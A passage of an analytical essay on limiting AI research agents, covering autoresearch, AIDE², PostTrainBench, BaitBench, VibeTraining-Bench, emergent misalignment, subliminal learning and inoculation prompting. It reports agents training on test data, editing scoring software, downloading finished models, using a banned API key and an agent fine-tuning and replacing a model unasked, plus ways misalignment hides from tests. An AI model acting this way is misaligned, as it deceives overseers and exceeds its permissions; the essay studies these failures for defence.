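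The gate also accepts any improvement, however small, which lets in lucky results. The last edit kept in the 83-experiment chart changed the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed sets the model's random starting weights, so the improvement came from luck rather than a better way to train. The new seed didn't help in a later session, and neither did another kept edit that raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. "These things are fragile," Karpathy commented. A lucky score also becomes the score to beat, so the gate may then reject edits that really help.

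Karpathy's notes show how much luck can affect a score. He trained one nanochat configuration seven times and measured each model on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The results ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three were below GPT-2's 0.2565. Bits per byte varies less from run to run, but the luckiest of 100 useless edits will still typically score about 2.5 standard deviations better than average.

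Repeated selection can also overfit to the validation text, favouring edits that help only on that text. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn’t Overfit*, observe that years of reusing benchmarks have caused surprisingly little overfitting. One possible explanation is that successful methods are simple. To test this, they check whether a fresh agent can reproduce another agent's performance from an extremely short prompt. A short description, such as "halve the batch size", can hold little information about a particular validation set. But "use seed 137" is also short, so simplicity doesn't protect against selecting a lucky training run.

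Ding and colleagues found that higher scores during the search did not always lead to higher scores on held-out tests. In a mathematics task, the reward function from a larger search scored 52.4% on the problems used for selection, against 50.2% for the one from a smaller search. The larger search's function did worse on one held-out test, with 42.0% against 46.4%, but better on another. If a held-out result influences a later revision, they require a new test for that revision.

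The nanochat result is the best evidence that much of autoresearch's gain was real, since the changes still worked on a model with twice as many layers. Karpathy also averaged five runs and checked two scores before accepting the new record. The average CORE score, 0.2690, was well above GPT-2's score, but bits per byte was only slightly better than the previous record (0.71808 compared with 0.71854), so he did not shorten training further. The test covered all 20 changes together, so some of them may have no effect.

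### Hidden scores in AIDE²

A developer can make the gate harder to game by hiding the scores that decide which changes are kept. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that does this. In AIDE², one agent rewrites the software that controls what another agent tries next and what it remembers, but doesn't change the weights of the underlying language model. The rewritten agent works on AI research tasks with a fixed budget. It receives a public score for each attempt, while AIDE² grades its final answers on private data. A rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher average grade.

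Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The working agent can't tune its answers to the private data, which is hidden from it. But the rewriting agent sees the grades, and with 99 attempts, a rewrite can still be selected because it scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search, so they also tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks not used in selection. It matched or beat the human-designed agent on all of them.

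They also measured reward hacking, which the grade did not cover. In 38 programming tests, agents wrote code to run faster in an isolated speed test, and the researchers checked whether the speedup held in a real training program. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. The agent's behaviour drifted in a welcome direction, but the gate would have accepted the same seven rewrites if the rate had risen.

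The final agent's code also included a fix for one task's hidden scoring script, which failed on every test case whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, not an exploit. But the agent's code could affect its own hidden score, and part of the rise in the grade may have come from the repaired script. A frozen evaluator would have blocked this useful fix, but an agent that finds such a fault could instead report it to a person, who would correct the script and score the baseline again.

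### Changes that nobody listed

Karpathy lets the agent edit only train.py, so his rule for edits covers every file. His guide contains no comparable rule for other actions, such as downloading an already trained model or starting another program. Every permission list leaves most possible actions unmentioned, so it needs a default for them. If it allows them by default, whoever writes the list has to foresee every harmful action. With a default of refusing them or sending them to a reviewer, failing to list a harmless action leads only to a false rejection.

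Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes an agent that, given a routine maintenance task, fine-tuned and replaced a model without being asked to. A default therefore has to cover more than file edits. It should also cover what the code reads, writes and contacts when it runs, and whether the agent may train or deploy a model at all. It should apply to files added later too, since permission to edit a whole folder includes them.

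Drug companies have a looser default for supportive information, but the regulator has already seen that information and had the chance to judge it less important. An unlisted change by an AI agent is often one that nobody has considered, which is a good reason to send it to a reviewer.

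## PostTrainBench: free choice of method, judged by results

Unlike Autoresearch, which confines an agent to one file, PostTrainBench lets an agent choose almost everything about how it trains a model, then scores the result on a test. A group based mainly in Tübingen released it in March 2026. Its bounds are almost purely outcome-defined, but the designers kept two rules about inputs and tightened them after agents cheated in early trials.

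Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, a target benchmark, one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on the benchmark as far as it can. The agent starts without code, training data or recommended settings, but it can run the scoring script at any time. Pairing four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks.

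In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The base model solved none of 20 sampled problems. The agent looked for public programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test problems, and began training on 203,000 examples. That job timed out after almost six hours, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A last attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model use.

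### Scores

Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the March paper. The table compares its results with those of the base models and the instruction-tuned versions that their makers released. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Base models | Opus 4.6 | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
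| BFCL | Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the makers' own post-training achieved smaller gains. Even so, more than a third of Opus 4.6's overall gain came from BFCL. Much of the improvement also came from learning to answer in the right format. On GPQA, the base models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they often failed to give an answer the script could read. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models averaged 18.1% overall.

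On narrow targets, agents sometimes outperform the companies that developed the models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent's model had to do only one thing. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the average score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That breadth belongs to the agent, since each of the 28 models it produces is trained for a single benchmark and tested only on that one.

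Scores have risen since March. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) list later official scores of 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In their own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4%. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the official ones, because they used a weaker chip but gave agents extra guidance and datasets downloaded in advance. The makers' own post-trained versions of the base models are still well ahead at 51.1%.

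### Two rules and a judge

The first input rule forbids training on the benchmark's test questions or answers. The second forbids substituting another model, such as a finished assistant from the internet, so the agent must fine-tune (train further) the base model it received. The instructions also tell the agent to leave the scoring script alone and stay in its own folder.

After the run, a language model judge, GPT-5.1 Codex, checks the agent's code against the two input rules and gives separate verdicts on test data and the choice of model. It may excuse an agent that only looked at the test questions, but not one that trained on them, even with different answers. If the judge finds that the agent broke either rule, the run gets the untrained base model's score.

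That penalty is mild. Suppose a base model scores 10%, honest training would raise it to 30%, and memorising the test would raise it to 90%. Cheating gains 80 points if the judge misses it and nothing if it is caught, so it beats honest training on average unless the judge catches at least 75% of cases. Agents probably don't make this calculation, because their instructions don't mention the judge or the penalty. But a developer who kept choosing the agent with the best average score could end up selecting for cheating.

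### How often agents broke the rules

The judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning test material in the training data, among the agents added in a later round of testing. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, or one run in seven, and eight of those 12 involved HumanEval. The other 11 were spread over four agents. Kimi K2.5 was flagged on four benchmarks and MiniMax M2.5 on two, while GPT-5.3 Codex had only one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

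In earlier runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data, with three of the four base models. This may have been a mistake, since the public copy of that data is labeled "train". Model substitution was much rarer. Rank and colleagues report one case in the later round, where Kimi K2.5 submitted the base model maker's own assistant after its own training attempts failed.

Contamination ranged from blatant to possibly accidental. Some agents trained directly on the test, or copied its questions into what they described as synthetic examples. Others studied which test questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples to match. One agent used a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the test. The agents generally knew the rule and often restated it while working.

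There is only thin evidence for Rank and colleagues' suggestion that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. The highest-scoring agent, Opus 4.6, had the most flags, but it also had three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, and so more chances to break a rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags.

### Why the score was not enough

A score on a test *T* fairly estimates how a model would do on all problems of that kind only if *T* played no part in the model's training. A model that has memorised the answers to *T* can score as well as one that has learned the skill, but it will do worse on problems outside *T*.

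In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) show that honest and cheating runs can produce similar scores. They ran PostTrainBench on HumanEval with Claude as the agent, sometimes deleting the four prohibitions from its instructions. They identified no cheating in four runs with the prohibitions, and the trained models scored between 5.5% and 67.7%. In five runs without them, the agent cheated in four, and the models from those four scored between 70.1% and 99.4%. A score of 99.4% from a 1.7-billion-weight model after two hours would be suspicious, but 70.1% is barely above the best honest score, which came from a larger model with more time. A score threshold would not reliably separate the honest models from the others, so the designers needed a rule about what went into the training.

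### How far to trust the judge

Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss contaminated runs and flag clean ones. If it caught 80% of contaminated runs and never flagged a clean one, Opus 4.6's 12 flags would imply 15 contaminated runs, and three inflated scores would have counted as real. The judge's instructions could also lead to inconsistent verdicts, because they list unclear cases of overlap as disallowed but require the judge to clear a run if the arguments against contamination outweigh those for it.

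Reading an agent's code may not reveal what is in a dataset that the code downloads, and ordinary training data often contains test material accidentally. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA checked the post-training data for its Nemotron 3.5 models against 30 benchmarks. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, because they matched 1,808 test questions in 22 of the benchmarks. It used a language model to examine a shortlist of likely matches, since a search for identical text would have missed many paraphrases and translations.

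A judge can also seem more accurate in development than it is in use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. In the same project, an automated optimiser raised its score by padding its explanations with words that the judge rated highly. PostTrainBench's judge has a different task, so these figures don't give its error rate. A developer would need to measure that rate on cases not used to tune the judge.

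### Rules added after each surprise

In early trials, one agent altered the scoring software to inflate its results and another downloaded a finished assistant. Rank and colleagues then made the instructions more explicit and added the judge. Agents also had access to an API key, a password for using OpenAI's models over the internet, because some benchmarks need it for scoring. They could use the key to generate training data, so Rank and colleagues banned that too. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the ban after about two and a half hours, then broke it at about hour seven, after several failed attempts at training. By then, the instruction was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

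Some tricks broke neither of the judged rules. Gemini 3 Pro once changed a label in its trained model's settings so that the scoring script would format the questions differently. It neither edited the script nor used test data, and it reported the trick in its final message.

The benchmark's team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to make reward hacking harder. Version 1.2, released in September, includes a judge for API use. Gao and colleagues note that agents may still train on answers from a stronger model running locally. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 of 28 runs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Whether this is a legitimate method or a shortcut to a higher score depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the designers have to decide that for every new method.

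PostTrainBench-Lite, a shorter variant that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, gives invalid runs a score of zero. It also rescales scores so that an untrained base model gets zero, so the penalty is much the same as in the original benchmark.

### BaitBench: shortcuts in the data

BaitBench, which Prasad and colleagues released in August 2026, measures how often agents take a shortcut that they could ignore. Its three tasks use tables of synthetic numbers instead of language models. As in autoresearch, the agent edits one file and tries to improve a score from a fixed evaluator. The researchers then rescore the agent's solution on hidden data.

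In the first task, each row of the table belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict

*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b*ₑ + noise.

Here *x* is a list of 50 features, *β*ᵀ*x* is a part of *y* that the agent can learn to predict from them, and *b*ₑ is an offset that depends only on the entity. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can do well there by averaging each entity's known values. The hidden data contain new entities, so averaging doesn't help with them. In the second task, rows in the public test have near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so any accuracy reliably above 50% on the public test must come from fitting that test.

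Judges classified 57.1% of the results from seven agents as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Opus 4.6, though Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in many of its runs. By task, the rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

These rates depend on a broad definition. A solution produced by ordinary optimisation could count as reward hacking if it failed on the hidden data. In the entity task, averaging an entity's training values broke no explicit rule in the basic instructions, and it would be sensible if the same users were going to return. In half the runs, however, Prasad and colleagues warned agents against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities, and the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. Asking agents to assess the validity of each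 experiment as they logged it made no difference. In most of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, the agent had noticed the shortcut or questioned its own method.

Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues had seen no clear cheating in autoresearch, even when they gave agents unattainable targets. They suspected that autoresearch's strict routine of experiments and logs helped prevent cheating. BaitBench uses much the same routine, so the routine alone can't be enough.

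The two judges agreed on 93.6% of verdicts, but they could see the hidden scores, which PostTrainBench's judge can't. They agreed less often on the coin-flip task, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. On that task, the median drop in accuracy from public to hidden data was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be hacking and half a point for the rest. This comparison works because the researchers knew the shortcut and removed it from the hidden data. If the hidden rows had come from the same entities as the public ones, averaging would have worked there too.

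### Barriers in place of rules

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) uses technical barriers to protect its test. Agents have eight A100 chips and 16 or 24 hours to improve a 9-billion-parameter model by changing its training data, its training code and, in two of the five tasks, the software that connects it to its tools. The test data never enter the agent's workspace, which has no access to the outside network, and grading takes place in a separate container. The agent can request scores on a separate set of validation problems. At the end it submits one system, which the grader tests once.

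Agents raised the average score from 22.7% to between 31.0% and 38.3%. A version post-trained by people scored 47.3%. GPT-6-Astra came first or tied for first on validation in four of the five tasks, but came first on the hidden test in only one. Validation favours lucky attempts, as autoresearch's gate does, but testing the final system only once keeps that luck out of the reported result.

Peng and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the barriers, so their scores don't show how much cheating the barriers prevented. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* made that comparison directly on other tasks and found that simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points. This was a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents completed as many tasks as before. BaitBench's written warning reduced reward hacking by only about a tenth,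 though the two benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison.

A rule protects the test only if the agent remembers and obeys it or the judge notices a breach, while a barrier works even if the agent has forgotten its instructions. If the API key had been in a separate grading container, GPT-5.1 Codex Max could not have used it at hour seven. Without network access, Kimi K2.5 could not have downloaded a finished assistant. A barrier around the test data also stops an agent from copying, paraphrasing or studying the questions, so nobody has to list those methods or decide which count as cheating.

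Blocking the network prevents the agent from searching for better data or reading about new methods, so Peng and colleagues have to supply the datasets themselves. This makes their regime more input-defined than PostTrainBench. The barriers also can't remove what the agent has already learned. One of the tests, SWE-bench Verified, consists of public programming problems, and an agent that saw them in its own training could write them into the new model's training data from memory. To prevent this, a developer would have to write new problems and keep them private, or inspect the data that the agent generates.

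## Fine-tuning on narrow data: small changes with wide effects

Inspecting the data that an agent generates doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, researchers trained models on a few thousand examples of insecure computer code, and the models began to praise Nazis and give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. These experiments and a smaller-scale follow-up show that limiting the size of a change can guarantee little about its effects. This matters to developers who might want to approve small changes in advance, for example by limiting the number of training examples or the number of weights that training may adjust.

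### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller dataset than the original one, to adapt a model to a task. It can adjust every weight, but that takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that adds to them.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, or tables of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for changing one of them. If the original matrix *W*₀ has *m* rows and *n* columns, the new matrix is

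*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, and training adjusts only these two matrices. The rank, *r*, limits how complex the change can be, while *α* controls its scale. If *m* and *n* are both 4,096, *W*₀ contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-32 adapter contains 262,144 numbers, and a rank-1 adapter contains 8,192, about 0.05% as many as *W*₀.

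### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers collected 6,000 examples of a request, such as "Write a function that copies a file", followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, and asked the models ordinary questions. When the researchers posed as someone tired of a husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

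Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less affected, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code.

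In one control, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The answers in the two datasets are identical and only the requests differ, as Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, so a reviewer who read only the answers could not have told the datasets apart. Giordani also calculated how each example would push some of a model's weights during training. Examples from the two datasets often pushed in unrelated or opposite directions. The calculation subtracts the average push first, which exaggerates the opposition, but the datasets clearly teach different things.

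Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect stronger with a smaller change. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to Quanta Magazine, these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than the ones trained on insecure code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that this line of work produced the effect with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers, and in models with as few as half a billion weights.

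### Why limits on size would not have stopped it

A cap on data volume would have to be below 6,000 examples to exclude the insecure code, which would also exclude a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning. Even a much lower cap might not be enough. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for the same unusual format. When a later question asked for that format, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time.

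A cap on the number of trained weights works no better, because *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-weight model with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest that LoRA allows. A low rank also doesn't keep the change to the weights small. In that experiment, *α* was 256, which multiplies *BA* by 256 at rank 1.

A developer could instead cap the size of the weight change itself. Write all the original weights as one long list, *θ*₀, and the change as *Δ*. For a small change, the effect on some measure of behaviour, *s*, is roughly

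*s*(*θ*₀ + *Δ*) − *s*(*θ*₀) ≈ |∇*s*| × |*Δ*| × cos *φ*.

The gradient, ∇*s*, points in the direction in which *s* rises fastest, and its length is how steeply *s* rises in that direction. The angle between the gradient and the weight change, *Δ*, is *φ*. The cap limits only |*Δ*|, the size of the change. A large change at right angles to the gradient barely affects *s*, while a small one along it can affect *s* a lot. A proof therefore needs a limit on the steepness as well as the cap to guarantee anything about behaviour.

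In emergent misalignment, a small change seems to have a wide effect. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model needs a smaller weight change to become generally misaligned than to misbehave only on the narrow task. Any cap on weight change loose enough to let a model learn the narrow misbehaviour alone would therefore also let it become broadly misaligned. The finding rules out the assumption that narrow effects come from smaller changes, but it doesn't establish how large a change useful training needs.

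### Replications, and tests that miss the effect

Later experiments confirm the effect and show that it varies greatly between models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated prompts at rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data.

The widest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate was *r*₀ before fine-tuning and *r*₁ after it, the score is

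(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(1 − *r*₀),

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to the model's size. Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, and some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the adapters may have reached too little of it to have much effect. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

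Domingues and colleagues also checked the eight questions that most studies have used since the original experiment. For insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers to those questions was 0.00, although discriminatory behaviour had risen by 0.18 on their own scale. In 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score on the eight questions, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. A developer who set a tolerance on that score alone would treat these models as equally safe.

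A tolerance on refusals could also miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues tried StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model will answer harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. They concluded that the problem shows up mostly in harmful answers to harmless questions. The original insecure-code model refused to give Betley's team a recipe for napalm, so it might have passed the tests in the invented envelope described earlier, which covered hazardous capability and refusals.

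Researchers still disagree about the cause. OpenAI researchers proposed that models learn many personas from their original training text, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. Giordani argues that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. In one of Giordani's tests, the insecure-code model and a model without any safety training gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer. Domingues and colleagues note that the explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, which makes them hard to test against one another.

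### Traits hidden in numbers

Reading the training data more carefully would not always help. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes an experiment in which a teacher that liked owls completed number sequences. After training on those numbers, the student named the owl as its favourite animal. The student's training set had 30,000 examples, according to Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*.

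Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with other animals. They told Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that it loved wolves, and had it continue number sequences. They kept only outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. When asked about its favourite animal, the copy mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training with a rank-32 adapter.

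Training on numbers can also transmit misalignment. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 911, from a misaligned teacher's output, but a student trained on the rest still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful references had survived the filtering. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't do better than chance at picking out those linked to a trait.

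In these experiments, the effect appeared only when student and teacher were very similar underneath, for example because both came from the same base model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both models start with weights *θ*₀, and the teacher's own training has moved its weights by a small amount *Δ*ₜ. Let *J* be the matrix of rates at which a model's outputs on number sequences change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*ₜ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

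*Δ*ₛ = *η J*ᵀ*JΔ*ₜ,

where *η* is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

*Δ*ₜ · *Δ*ₛ = *η*|*JΔ*ₜ|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about, unless *JΔ*ₜ is zero. It may pick up the teacher's other traits on the way. If the student starts from different weights, its own *J* is different and nothing guarantees an overlap.

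A rule that approves data by its content would accept the wolf numbers, because their content is harmless. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) say in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard data audits would not catch the signal. A developer could also restrict the data's origin by allowing model-written data only from a teacher that has passed safety tests or has a different base model from the student. Either condition could still let a trait through, because the teacher's tests may have missed it, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different base models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

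Subliminal learning is also fragile. The 50.4% rate was measured with the same system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, in training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the rate was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues found that the effect weakened at very low and very high ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Full fine-tuning is still a poor safeguard, because it can pass on a trait with a suitable learning rate and enough data.

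A volume limit is more useful against subliminal learning than against emergent misalignment because subliminal learning needs more data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. But a student model may absorb something without showing it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers biased teachers by adding a vector to their activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. Students learned to imitate the effect of that vector even when their stated preferences didn't change.

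### Predicting the effect before training

A defender of input-defined bounds can answer that a person reading the data is the wrong check, because the model's activations may reveal more. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to use them. To find a vector for "evil", researchers ask a model *N* questions twice, once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful. If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are its average activations in the two cases, the vector is

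*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*₊(*q*ᵢ) − *h*₋(*q*ᵢ)].

To check a training example, a developer compares the activations its answer produces with those from the model's own answer to the same question. If the example's activations lie much further along *v*, training on it is likely to make the model more evil. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes evidence that these vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the check catches examples that filters based on language models miss.

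A limit on this measure would be a true input-defined bound, since the developer can apply it before training. But each vector represents a trait that somebody chose to look for, so a developer who has no vector for flattery will not detect data that teaches it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which questions would draw bad answers. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a question was, the more evil the answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the best-performing layer, so the correlation looks stronger than it would for single questions in a new case. Zhang, Weckauff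 and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that they could predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from activations before it.

These predictions help a developer choose tests, but the developer still has to decide whether to accept the data. The format of the data matters as well as its meaning. When Li and colleagues compared the same content written as advice and as code, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different models. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. A detector built from known cases of bad advice might therefore miss insecure code.

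In a study of subliminal learning, Hadley and Gultepe used a vector to bias a teacher model and found that the training gradients from the teacher's data correlated with that vector. This correlation could become the basis of an audit, although Hadley and Gultepe already knew which vector to look for.

### One sentence in the training prompt

In the teaching control, changing the request prevented most of the harm from training on the same code. Inoculation prompting turns this into a method. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, then removed it for testing. Emergent misalignment fell sharply on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to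 change more generally.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained a model on Spanish answers written in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, but often still in capitals. Another paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found in a small experiment that an instruction's effect on the model before training predicted its effect when used in training. A developer could therefore compare several instructions before training the model.

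One of Tan and colleagues' datasets consists of answers that express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers are harmless, yet training on them caused emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. This result is a problem for anyone who approves training data by its content.

If a single sentence in a training prompt can change what a model learns from a dataset, an envelope has to cover the prompts as well as the data source. Approval could require a particular inoculation prompt and forbid the agent from editing it. Otherwise, an agent could remove the prompt to save computation and make training on an approved dataset harmful.

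### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Inoculation can also make a model look safer than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler dataset with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. When given the training instruction again, they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some even did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

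Mixing bad data with good data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 of them, the rate under the coding prompt was 0.41%, still higher than without the prompt.

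The teaching control had the same flaw in GPT-4.1. Models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed little of this effect.

An agent could exploit the weakness without meaning to hide anything. If its proposal fails the standard test questions, adding ordinary conversations to the training data is a sensible repair. The proposal may then pass even though the model still misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain cue. A gate that considers both the training data and the test results has a better chance of catching this, because the developer can write test prompts that resemble the data, such as fishing questions for a model trained on seafood recipes. When Dubiński and colleagues did this with a model trained on poisonous fish recipes, 8.7% of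 its replies to a person bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

### Limits on divergence

A developer could try to limit all changes in a model's answers at once, without naming each behaviour. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a prompt *x*, let *p*₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and *p*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the fine-tuned model does. Then

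KL(*x*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) ln[*p*(*y*|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*|*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically on *x*.

Kaczér and colleagues used this as a penalty, minimising the usual error plus 0.1 times the divergence, calculated on the training data. They compared it with inoculation, adding 5% of ordinary, safe examples, and persona-vector steering, which adds the "evil" vector to the activations during training so that training doesn't have to move the weights in that direction. All figures are percentages.

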